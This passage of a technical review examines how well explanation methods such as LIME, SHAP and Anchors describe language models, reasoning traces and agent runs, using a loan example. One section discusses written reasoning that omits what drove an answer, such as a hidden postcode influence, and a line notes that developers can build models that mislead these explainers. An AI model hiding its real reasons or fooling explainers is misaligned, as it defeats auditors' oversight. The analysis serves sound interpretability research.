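Liu and colleagues summarize such results as over 90% fidelity, meaning over 90% of the fidelity that GPT-4o's own explanations achieve. For whole film reviews, the surrogate from the 7B model mispredicted almost three in ten of GPT-4o's answers. A poor explanation can also score well on this measure. If 85% of the perturbations leave the answer unchanged, a surrogate that always predicts the original answer is right 85% of the time, even if it is wrong about individual words.

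They report an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. That figure matches their results for the best cheap model on each task, assuming it runs on the user's own computer at no cost. If the user pays for access to the cheap models, the saving is about 87% by their numbers. For GPT-4o mini, which is already cheap, the saving with paid access is about 75%. Exam questions were the most expensive task, at about 18% of the full price even with no charge for the cheap model, because the user still pays for GPT-4o during the first check and whenever the two models disagree.

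The most convincing evidence comes from using the explanations to edit prompts. Liu and colleagues removed worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, starting with those an explanation ranked lowest, and stopped before performance fell below 90% of the original. On school maths problems, they could remove 35.5% of the examples using explanations from a cheap model, compared with 37.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 25.3% when removing at random. In another test, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy on film-review sentences fell below 80%. Removing the examples that the cheap model's explanations scored negatively brought accuracy back to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own.

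None of the 12 models in the study is built to reason at length before answering, and Liu and colleagues expect weaker agreement on tasks such as complex symbolic logic. *TokenShapley* (2025) substitutes a much simpler nearest-neighbour model, because Shapley values for such models are quick to compute. With such a simple substitute, it is even more important to check that it behaves like the language model.

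### When the model writes its reasoning first

Suppose a language model reads our applicant's loan application and writes "The loan is secured" before it answers "Approve". It bases the first sentence on the collateral and the guarantor, and the answer on her income and that sentence. It works like Model A, except that anyone can read the intermediate step.

When a program removes the collateral from the prompt, it can keep the sentence the model already wrote and check whether the answer changes, or it can have the model write everything again. It can also score that sentence as a separate feature and then pass the sentence's score back to the prompt. The table shows the SHAP scores for each choice, with "no" for absent features.

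| Treatment of "The loan is secured" | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it fixed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the model rewrite it after each removal | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Score it, then pass its credit back | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When the sentence is held fixed, collateral and guarantor get an attribution of zero, because the sentence already contains everything they contributed. This correctly describes what the model used in its last step, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether her collateral helped.

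Letting the model rewrite the sentence gives the same scores as for Model A, and these scores also leave out the step. When the reasoning is longer, removing one sentence from a maths problem may also lead the model to choose a different method and write an entirely different solution. The score still measures how much the answer depends on that sentence, but it no longer describes the reasoning that the user read.

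Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use the third approach.

1. For each sentence the model wrote, score the influence of every prompt sentence and every earlier written sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that the scores for each written sentence add up to 1.
3. Pass the credit back to the prompt along every path.

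If the matrix A holds the scaled scores, the total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

Here, I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers paths through one written sentence, and so on. In the loan example, the collateral's 1/4 comes entirely from the second term, because the collateral influences "Approve" only through the written sentence.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on maths problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Passing credit back gave better coverage than adding up only the direct prompt scores in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method. With scores based on replacing sentences, coverage for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.19 to 0.44. The best result overall was only 0.64. The measure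 assumes that a good explanation divides credit almost equally among the relevant sentences, but the model may not rely on them equally.

In 80 further tests, they deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. Passing credit back did better in every test, though often only slightly. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the comparison did not include LIME-like surrogates. Setting negative scores to zero also hides evidence against the answer. If the model writes "However, her income is irregular" and approves the loan anyway, the explanation gives that sentence a score of zero, even though it counted against approval.

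### Scoring the steps by resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) score each sentence of a model's reasoning by how much it changes the final answer. The name is unrelated to Anchors rules. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, and chose ten difficult maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences per solution.

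To score one sentence, they proceed as follows.

1. Cut the solution just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the first set, drop the runs in which the model replaced the sentence with one of similar meaning.
4. Compare how often each answer appears in the two sets, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and grows as they move apart.

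The third step can change the score considerably. Suppose a sentence states a plan, and the model would write the same plan in half of the new runs anyway. The model reaches the right answer in 90% of runs with the plan and 40% of runs without it, and all the other runs give the same wrong answer. Without step 3, the first set mixes both kinds of run and is right 65% of the time, so the score is 0.23. With step 3, the score is 0.75.

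This method has an advantage over LIME's word deletion because it replaces a sentence with one the model might have written. But it needs a lot of compute, since scoring all 144 sentences takes about 14,400 new runs, some thousands of tokens long.

A method that takes less compute than resampling interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues found that calculations scored highest with forced answers, while sentences that make a plan or express doubt about an earlier step scored highest with resampling. A calculation may contain the answer, but once the model has chosen a plan, it will often carry out the same calculation in every run.

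In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked towards 20, since each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. In sentence 13, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had only chosen a method and had not yet calculated anything.

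As a check, Bogdan and colleagues hid each sentence from the model in turn and measured how this changed its predictions for each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences close together. The researchers consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things. Relying on either method alone to judge a particular sentence would still be risky.

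Resampling has the same problem that we saw with collateral and guarantor in Model A. If either of two sentences is enough to lead the model to its answer, replacing only one changes little, so both get low scores. Bogdan and colleagues list such cases among their unresolved questions.

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) used the same kind of analysis on problems whose premises contradict common knowledge. With an ordinary prompt, the most influential steps recalled facts or expressed uncertainty. With a prompt to first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation became the most influential, and accuracy rose. A ranking of reasoning steps may therefore hold only for one way of prompting the model.

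### Whether written reasoning shows what drove the answer

A model's written reasoning could fail to explain its answer in two ways. The answer might be fixed before the model writes the reasoning, so the text has no effect on it. Or the text might affect the answer but leave out another influence.

The resampling results are good evidence against the first possibility for hard maths problems, since changing a single sentence could turn a mostly wrong set of answers into a mostly right one. But Bogdan and colleagues chose problems on which the model was unsure of the answer, where reasoning is most likely to affect it. They also scored only the sentences before the point at which more than 98% of new runs gave the same answer. Whatever the model wrote after that point had almost no effect on its answer, even if it reads like part of the argument.

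Resampling reveals little about what the reasoning leaves out. Suppose our applicant's form includes her postcode, and the model is more willing to approve loans in some areas. The model writes "She has an income and the loan is secured", and never mentions the postcode. Replacing that sentence may well change the answer, so the sentence gets a high score even though the reasoning omits the postcode's influence. A flat explanation can reveal that influence if a program changes the postcode, lets the model write everything again and gets a different decision.

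Bogdan and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not match a model's internal reasoning. They cite two papers from 2025, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* and *Chain-of-thought reasoning in the wild is not always faithful*. These findings are compatible with the resampling results, because a step can influence the answer even if the written reasoning is incomplete. For a loan decision, the written reasoning is therefore useful for finding a mistaken step, but it can't rule out that the model used something it shouldn't have.

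### Tracing a claim through an agent's run

An agent's run contains messages from the user, results from tools such as databases, and messages that the agent wrote itself. Tang and colleagues give an example from airline customer service. In message 28, the agent tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". It had worked this out in message 24 from the customer's health problem (message 23) and a booking record (message 9), which it had found using the user ID in message 3.

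A flat attribution gives the highest score to message 27, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. Tang and colleagues instead trace the claim backwards.

1. Score all earlier messages for their influence on the claim, and keep the top three.
2. If a message comes from the user or the system instructions, stop there.
3. If it is the result of a tool, go to the message in which the agent called that tool.
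4. If the agent wrote it, explain that message in the same way, for up to eight rounds.

They compared the results with reference graphs for 3,970 claims from 685 conversations. On airline and shopping conversations, a single round found 18% of the original sources on average, and tracing backwards found 87%. Part of this gap comes from a setting that limits a single round to three messages, but tracing backwards still scored much higher on a measure that also penalizes wrong messages. The flat methods did well on claims that came directly from one source.

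Most of the scores in these tests came from the model's attention weights, not from LIME or SHAP. Scores based on removing text worked almost as well when traced back the same way, so the weakness seems to come from stopping after one round.

The results show where information in a conversation came from, which is not necessarily what the agent used. GPT-4.1 wrote the airline and shopping conversations, and Tang and colleagues analysed them with other, smaller models. Language models also drew the reference graphs, although people checked some of them. Even a method that only compared the meanings of messages found 77% of the sources with tracing, up from 40% without it. Finding the source may be enough for checking the insurance claim, because the employee needs to know which record to look at, but it wouldn't prove that the agent relied on that record.

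### The Vector Institute study

In February 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues compared attributions with a method in which a language model reads the log of an agent's run and labels the agent's errors. They concluded that attributions work for single predictions but cannot reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run.

The first part of the study used classifiers that decide whether a job advertisement is for an IT job. The researchers altered the inputs slightly and measured how closely the ranking of features stayed the same, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. The average was 0.86 for a linear model and 0.61 for a small neural network. A linear model gives each word the same weight in every text, so we would expect its rankings to be stable. The scores don't show whether either set of explanations was correct, but the neural network's lower score is a reason not to assume that attributions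 are reliable for every prediction.

In the second part, an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 was then given each log, but not the result, and gave a yes/no label for each of six kinds of error. A state-tracking error, for example, means the agent lost track of the situation, perhaps by using an outdated booking. Chaduvula and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to predict success from the six labels, and applied SHAP to it.

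| Error according to GPT-5 | Failed runs | Successful runs | Average size of SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions do not fit the goal | 63.2% | 41.9% | 0.473 |
| State tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% | 0.422 |
| Incorrect use of a tool | 31.6% | 45.2% | 0.415 |
| Wrong choice of tool | 26.3% | 29.0% | 0.122 |
| Poor recovery from errors | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.115 |
| Departure from the plan | 21.1% | 12.9% | 0.090 |

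The agent succeeded in 37.5% of runs with a state-tracking error and 73.5% of runs without one. Chaduvula and colleagues write in their abstract that such errors reduce the probability of success by 49%, but this is only a correlation. A difficult task could cause both the error and the failure. The judge can also often tell from the log how the task ended, even without being told, and this could influence which errors it marks.

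The paper's counts are also inconsistent. The percentages fit 10 errors in 19 failed runs and 6 in 31 successful ones, but another table gives 22 failures and 28 successes. If three of the runs counted as successes were really failures, the shares would range from 45% of failed runs against 21% of successful ones to 59% against 11%. State-tracking errors would still be more common in failed runs, but the strength of the result is uncertain. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 with 19 and 31 runs, and about 0.13 in the least favourable case with 22 and 28. State tracking also had the largest gap of the six kinds of error tested, and testing six makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

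The second benchmark, AssistantBench, has 33 web research tasks. The agent, which used GPT-4.1, succeeded in only two of them, or 6%, although the paper also gives its accuracy as 17.39%. GPT-5 found a wrong choice of tool in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. Chaduvula and colleagues call such errors hard blockers, but two successes are too few to show what separates success from failure. Even if these errors were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither success contained one.

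The test of SHAP doesn't support the conclusion about attributions. The researchers applied SHAP to the logistic regression, so they didn't remove parts of the agent's prompt, its tool results or its earlier messages to see what changed. GPT-5 had already reduced each log to six yes/no labels, and no method could use those labels to find the step where a run went wrong. The SHAP averages also ignore direction, which is why incorrect tool use scores almost as high as state tracking, even though it was more common in successful runs.

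The labels are also weak evidence about why a single run failed. GPT-5 found poor recovery from errors in about two thirds of both failed and successful runs, so finding it in a failed run does almost nothing to explain the failure. Nine of the 19 failed runs had no state-tracking error. GPT-5's comments are still a sensible place to start, because someone reading the log with them may find the fault faster than with a list of scores. But the study doesn't compare GPT-5's labels with faults that people had located independently, so it can't show how often the labels are right.

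Researchers could test a suspected step directly by correcting it and restarting the agent from that point many times, as Bogdan and colleagues do with sentences. If the agent had used an outdated booking in step 12, they could insert the current one and count how many new runs succeed. They would also need to restart from step 12 without the correction, because an agent that behaves partly at random may succeed on a second attempt anyway.

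## Checking an explanation before relying on it

LIME, SHAP and Anchors return an answer even when the surrogate fits badly or the scores are mostly noise, and many users don't know how to tell. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

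The following checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding.

| Check | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | a question the method doesn't answer | errors in the explanation itself |
| 2. Repeat with new seeds | sampling noise | errors that recur in every run |
| 3. Vary the settings and the encoding | results that depend on an arbitrary choice | errors common to every choice tried |
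| 4. Measure the fit on fresh perturbations | a surrogate of the wrong shape, or a rule that passed by luck | failures on other kinds of input |
| 5. Change the named features | wrong expectations about what alters the output | combinations nobody tried |
| 6. Use a model with known workings | software or settings that fail in simple cases | failures that only complicated models cause |
| 7. Compare methods and equally accurate models | conclusions that hold for one method or model only | errors they share |

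### State the claim

"Income was important" is too vague to check. A loan officer who reads that income has the highest score may want to say that the model would refuse this applicant without her income, which one query to the model settles. Or the officer may want to say that income explains why the model rates the applicant above the average, which requires SHAP with the average applicant as background.

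Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should decide what an explanation is for and make falsifiable claims before developing more methods. Users, too, often start with a method rather than a purpose. In the survey, 18 of the 34 users chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it.

### Repeat with new seeds

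A stability check runs the explanation 10 or 20 times, changing only the random seed, and compares the spread in scores with the difference that matters for the claim. If income's score varies between 0.28 and 0.34 and the guarantor's between 0.25 and 0.31, a single run can't show which is higher. For Anchors, the check counts how often each rule appears.

More perturbations reduce this variation, but agreement between runs only rules out sampling noise.

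Sometimes the explanations are stable for each applicant but differ sharply between two similar applicants. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that the model's behavior may change abruptly between them, and then faithful explanations should differ. Querying the model at several points between the two applicants will help show whether there is such a change.

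### Vary the settings and the encoding

The settings to vary are the kernel width and number of features for LIME, the background data for SHAP, and the threshold and perturbation distribution for Anchors. How the table records each feature also matters. Suppose Model A's lender replaces the income column with two columns, "salary above the minimum" and "permanent contract", and requires both. The same applicants get loans as before, but when absent features are set to "no", each new column scores 5/12 and collateral's score falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

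Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how the common practice of sorting ages into bins affects explanations. He trained a random forest on American census data to predict high incomes and left it unchanged throughout. Before each query, he replaced the person's age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins of equal width, he entered everyone under about 41 as 29.2 years old. He explained the predictions for 120 people with KernelSHAP and LIME, and compared how much binning changed age's score with how much the score changed when he reran the same explanation.

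| Age bins | SHAP: change divided by rerun noise | LIME: change divided by rerun noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's change exceeded its noise in all six conditions, and LIME's in two. LIME's ratios were low enough that someone who ran it once on each version couldn't have separated the effect of binning from noise. Binning may still have had an effect, because Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so both explanations shared their perturbations, while the noise figure compares different seeds.

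LIME's scores were also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than KernelSHAP's. This may be partly because KernelSHAP queried the forest 60,000 times per explanation and LIME only 5,000.

SHAP's larger response is not necessarily a fault, because binning changed the ages that the forest received and SHAP's scores have to add up to the resulting output. The changes were also small in absolute terms. The median was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability with three equal-width bins, and about 0.1 percentage points with ten bins of either kind.

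Binning barely changed the rankings. The median correlation between the rankings before and after never fell below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. In this experiment, claims about which features mattered most were therefore less sensitive to the encoding than claims about how much age contributed. Patel tested one feature, one dataset and one forest, so the numbers may not apply to other models.

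### Measure the fit on fresh perturbations

A useful check for LIME is to measure how well the already fitted surrogate predicts the model's outputs on new perturbations. Reusing the perturbations it was fitted on makes the surrogate look more accurate than it is, especially if there were few of them. Testing the surrogate on real records close to the input is also worthwhile.

For SHAP, a correct total doesn't replace this test, because KernelSHAP forces the total to be right.

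The final rule from Anchors should have its precision estimated again on a new sample, because the search can select a rule that did well by chance. If 20 candidate rules each have a true precision of 0.94, just below the threshold, and each is tested on 50 perturbations, any one rule has a 4.5% chance of holding on all 50. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 60%. The confidence bounds in the published search should limit this problem, and the new sample shows whether they did.

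An explanation can change while its fit stays nearly the same. In Patel's study, LIME's median R-squared was between 0.543 and 0.545 in every condition, including the one where the score for age changed by three times its noise.

### Change the named features

To check an explanation, a user writes down how the output should change if the explanation is right, before querying the model. LIME makes this easy because its surrogate gives a predicted output for every combination of features. The user then changes each named feature, changes the most important ones together, and compares the results with the predictions. The user also changes some features that the explanation ranked low. If the output moves just as much for those, the explanation does not show what the model responds to.

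New values should be plausible alongside the rest of the record.

This check matters most for SHAP because a SHAP score doesn't predict the effect of a small change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the score can fail to give any information about that effect.

### Why a score may not show how the output responds

Suppose four models rate applicants by monthly income alone. One applicant earns 4,000, and SHAP compares her with a baseline applicant who earns 2,000. Because income is the only feature, its SHAP score for each model is the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants.

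| Model | Output at 2,000 | At 3,500 | At 4,000 | At 4,200 | SHAP score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises steadily | 0.30 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| peaks at 3,500, then falls | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| flat from 3,500 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| lower start, same slope near 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The applicant wants to know whether earning 200 more would help. Her score is 0.30 whether the raise would help, hurt or make no difference. The first and last models respond the same way to the raise but give her different scores.

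The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method has local accuracy, meaning its scores and the base value add up to the model's output. When a model is a sum of one-feature parts, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own part alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Adding columns that the model ignores therefore doesn't help, because income would still get the scores in the table.

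Suppose a user decides from the score alone whether the output is rising or falling. Sensitivity is her lowest chance of being right across all the rising models, and specificity is her lowest chance across all the falling ones. The theorem states:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Any score can come from either a rising model or a falling one. If the user answers "rising" with probability p, she is right with probability p when the model is rising and 1 − p when it is falling. One of these probabilities is at most 1/2, so in the worst case she does no better than tossing a coin.

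The result requires a class of models rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, such as neural networks of reasonable size, and some of the background must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. It doesn't cover linear models, because their weights can be worked out from the scores and the background. Knowing more about the model also helps. For example, if the lender has built its model so that the output never falls as income rises, the second model in the table is impossible. If the change is small enough, the user can rely on the gradient, which is the slope at the input itself.

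The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to a particular total. They can still be wrong, since a wide neighbourhood can hide the model's slope near the input.

The formal result assumes features that can take many values, but SHAP can mislead in the same way with yes/no features. A lenient lender might approve anyone with an income, and also anyone with both collateral and a guarantor. If absent features are set to "no", an applicant with all three gets scores of 2/3 for income and 1/6 each for collateral and the guarantor, the same as under Model A. If she lost her income, Model A would refuse her, but the lenient lender would still approve her.

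These are worst cases, and the scores may be more reliable for a trained model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study how often the sign of a score is wrong on average. For models of the form axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. With n = 2 and a background that averages 0 and has an average square of 0.6, the signs differ in about 30% of cases. But a single baseline of 0.8 also meets their stated conditions, and it gives only about 2%. The result therefore needs a further condition on the background.

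Their experiments are better evidence of how the methods perform in practice. They trained neural networks on eight datasets, varied one feature at a time within 10% of its range, and tested whether attributions showed how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance. LIME and two gradient methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image test was harsh because each feature was a single pixel.

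Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. For our applicant, that means running the model with an income of 4,200.

### A what-if test with simulated and real users

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested explanations on a similar question, whether the output increases when a particular feature increases. They trained a simulated user, itself a machine-learning model, on many examples with known answers, each containing an input, a prediction and an explanation. The examples came from different datasets and models, so the simulated user couldn't simply memorize how one model behaves.

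LIME's explanations helped with this task and SHAP's did not, both for simulated users and for people. A likely reason is that the task suits LIME. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 to its output for every 1,000 of annual income, the average income is 50,000, and an applicant earns 40,000. SHAP gives her income a score of −0.1 because she earns less than average, even though a raise would increase the model's output. LIME, with its bins switched off, estimates the slope, so it gives income a positive coefficient that matches the effect of a raise.

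The simulated users learned from labelled examples and had no human biases, so their accuracy doesn't predict how well people will do. Chen, Johnson and colleagues intend simulated users as a cheap way to choose which explanations to test on people. The result also doesn't make LIME better in general, because a user who asks why this applicant scored below average needs the −0.1.

### Test the method on a model with known workings

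The lender can replace its model with the scorecard, keep the same data and settings, and check whether the explanation is correct. If absent features are set to "no", SHAP should return 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the software, the encoding or the number of samples. Carmichael and Scheirer tested explainers this way on models built from known parts.

Another version of this test adds a column of random numbers, which should get a score near zero. The test is valid only if the model is known to ignore the column. A trained model may use it by accident, and a score further from zero would then be correct.

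Passing such a test does not guarantee that an explanation of a complicated model is reliable. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation tells us beyond the prediction itself.

1. Start with a class of models that could be in use, such as all decision trees.
2. Keep those that give the observed prediction for this input.
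3. Of these, keep the ones that would also get the observed explanation.
4. Compare the complexity of the two remaining sets.

An explanation is informative if the set of models that are still possible after seeing it is less complex than the set that was possible before. Günther and colleagues measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is higher when the models in a set can fit random labels more closely.

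A simpler measure is the number of models that fit the explanation, and the loan example is small enough to count them. There are 128 possible yes/no models that approve the applicant with all three features. Only 6 of them produce SHAP scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 with "no" as the baseline, but those 6 include both Model A and the lenient lender.

In a richer class, the models consistent with an explanation can be as complex as before. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP and Anchors are not informative for decision trees in general, and that gradients are not informative for all differentiable functions. A smooth function can have any slope at one point and still do almost anything elsewhere. The explanations become informative if the user also knows that the trees are shallow, or that the function's slope and curvature are small. Another option is to guarantee that an explanation holds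 throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

Günther and colleagues conclude that without such information, these explanations provide no tangible information about complex models. Their definition doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because an explanation can rule out many models without making the remaining set less complex. Trained forests also differ from arbitrary trees. But the results show why a lender who publishes scores should also publish something about the model, such as the depth of its trees.

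### Compare methods and equally accurate models

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Bove and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP rest on different assumptions, so we should expect their results to differ even if both are faithful. Users who don't know this may lose trust in the system or pick the explanation from the more popular method. It is better to ask which method addresses the claim.

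Agreement between methods is weak support for an explanation. LIME and SHAP both rank income first for Model A, but neither shows that collateral and the guarantor can replace each other.

A second comparison keeps the method and changes the model. On 24 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares the SHAP scores of four tree ensembles and a logistic regression, using only inputs that all five models label the same way. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. With LIME, on five of the datasets, the averages were closer together, at 0.66 and 0.58.

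For 200 people in the American census data, one of the tree ensembles relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore get a different impression from each model. Both explanations could be correct, because models that agree on labels can still differ elsewhere. The disagreement is a reason not to present one model's explanation as the only possible explanation for a decision.

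The paper attributes the difference to the kind of model, but its evidence has two weaknesses. It used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, so some of the disagreement may come from the explainers. Its control experiment compared two XGBoost ensembles trained with different seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1. With default settings, XGBoost makes no random choices during training, so the two ensembles were probably identical.

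The paper also suggests averaging the rank correlations across all pairs of models for a given input. When the average across four models was above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time. When it was below 0.5, the fifth agreed 34.1% of the time. The cut-offs came from the same datasets, so a lender would need to test them on its own data.

### Checking explanations from outside

Most of these checks require querying the model freely, which applicants and consumer groups usually can't do. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, each with the model's decision and the provider's explanation, and wants to know how often the explanations are wrong about the model.

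An auditor can treat an explanation as a simple rule and the region in which it should hold. For Anchors, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the same region. If an anchor requires income and collateral and covers a quarter of applicants, a sample of 100 contains about 25 cases to check. If a rule has 20 independent conditions and half of applicants satisfy each one, it covers about one applicant in a million, so even a sample of 10,000 will probably contain no second case.

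Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that checking explanations takes more data as the regions they cover shrink, and argue that in problems with many features the regions are often far too small. The result applies to Anchors, LIME and gradient methods, but not to SHAP, whose scores don't come with a region, or to an auditor who can query the model on inputs she chooses. She could take the applicant's record, keep the values of the features in the rule fixed, and change the others.

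An auditor who can query a model still can't assume good faith, because developers can build models for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations. An explanation can also be accurate in its region but unhelpful. For example, a rule that applies to only one applicant is always right, but an auditor learns nothing from it beyond the decision itself.

### From the model to the world

A score can describe a model correctly even when the model is wrong about the world. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data, such as which features make customers leave. This aim seems common, since 20 of the 34 respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey wanted explanations to help them understand patterns in data.

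Such a conclusion depends on the model capturing the pattern, the explanation describing the model correctly, and the researcher interpreting the score correctly. Suppose half of all applicants have a guarantor, and having one adds 1/6 to the scorecard's total. For an applicant without one, the SHAP score for the guarantor is 1/6 × (0 − 1/2) = −1/12. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the negative score that guarantors lower the total.

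Ragodos and colleagues generated data from simple linear formulas, trained accurate models on them, and compared the explanations with the true effects. SHAP and LIME often got even the signs of the effects wrong, and they did worse as the number of features grew. For SHAP, this is partly because its scores are defined differently from the effects, as in the guarantor example. There, dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average recovers the 1/6. Ragodos and colleagues found that this kind of correction helped but didn't solve the problem.

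Even when an estimate of how two quantities vary together is correct, one may not cause the other. For example, applicants with guarantors might repay more often because they come from richer families, rather than because of the guarantor. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and then testing them separately.

### Checking the loan explanation

Suppose the lender wants to tell the applicant who has all three features, "You qualified mainly because of your income, and you would keep the loan without your guarantor." The lender has SHAP scores of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 for Model A.

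Repeating the calculation gives the same result, because with three features the program can use every coalition. Changing the background or the encoding can change the result. Income gets no credit if we compare the applicant with someone who has only an income, and if the lender merges collateral and guarantor into one "security" column, income ties with it. The word "mainly" is therefore too strong unless the lender states which comparison and encoding it used.

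LIME's surrogate has an R-squared of 0.73 with equal weights, a sign that adding up separate effects does not fully account for the model's output. Changing the features shows where this approach goes wrong. The SHAP column below gives the output a reader would expect after features are removed, calculated by subtracting their scores from the original output.

| Change to the application | LIME's surrogate | SHAP scores subtracted | Model A |
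|---|---|---|---|
| no guarantor | 0.75 | 5/6 | 1 |
| no collateral | 0.75 | 5/6 | 1 |
| neither kind of security | 0.50 | 2/3 | 0 |
| no income | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0 |

The applicant would keep the loan without her guarantor, but we know this from the model's output, not from the scores. Both LIME and SHAP suggest that losing all her security would be less serious than losing her income, but either loss would lead to a refusal.

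On the scorecard, the SHAP software returns the correct weights, so it works. But Model A has the same scores, and the subtracted scores in the table are the same as the scorecard's outputs. Anchors may return "income and collateral", which supports the claim about the guarantor because income and collateral are enough without her. If it returns "income and guarantor" instead, the result neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

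A better message would be: "You would still have qualified without your guarantor, as long as you had the collateral. You would not have qualified without your income, or with neither collateral nor a guarantor." Checking this message takes three queries. It would be wrong for the lenient lender, even though the SHAP scores are the same for both lenders.

### Which method suits which question

| Question | Suitable method | What to check first |
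|---|---|---|
| Why does this output differ from that of a typical case? | SHAP | whether the background represents the right comparison |
| Roughly how does the output respond near this input? | LIME, or a gradient for very small changes | local fit and kernel width |
| Which features are enough to keep this decision? | Anchors, or a logic-based method if the model is open | precision on fresh perturbations |
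| Would a particular change alter the decision? | a direct query | whether the changed record is realistic |
| Do features reinforce or replace one another? | interaction scores, or changing features together | larger combinations |
| Did the model use a particular intermediate step? | an intervention on the stored value | whether the value means what its label claims |
| Which step caused an agent to fail? | correcting the step and rerunning many times | reruns without the correction |
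| Does a feature affect the outcome in the world? | an experiment or a causal study | its assumptions about other causes |
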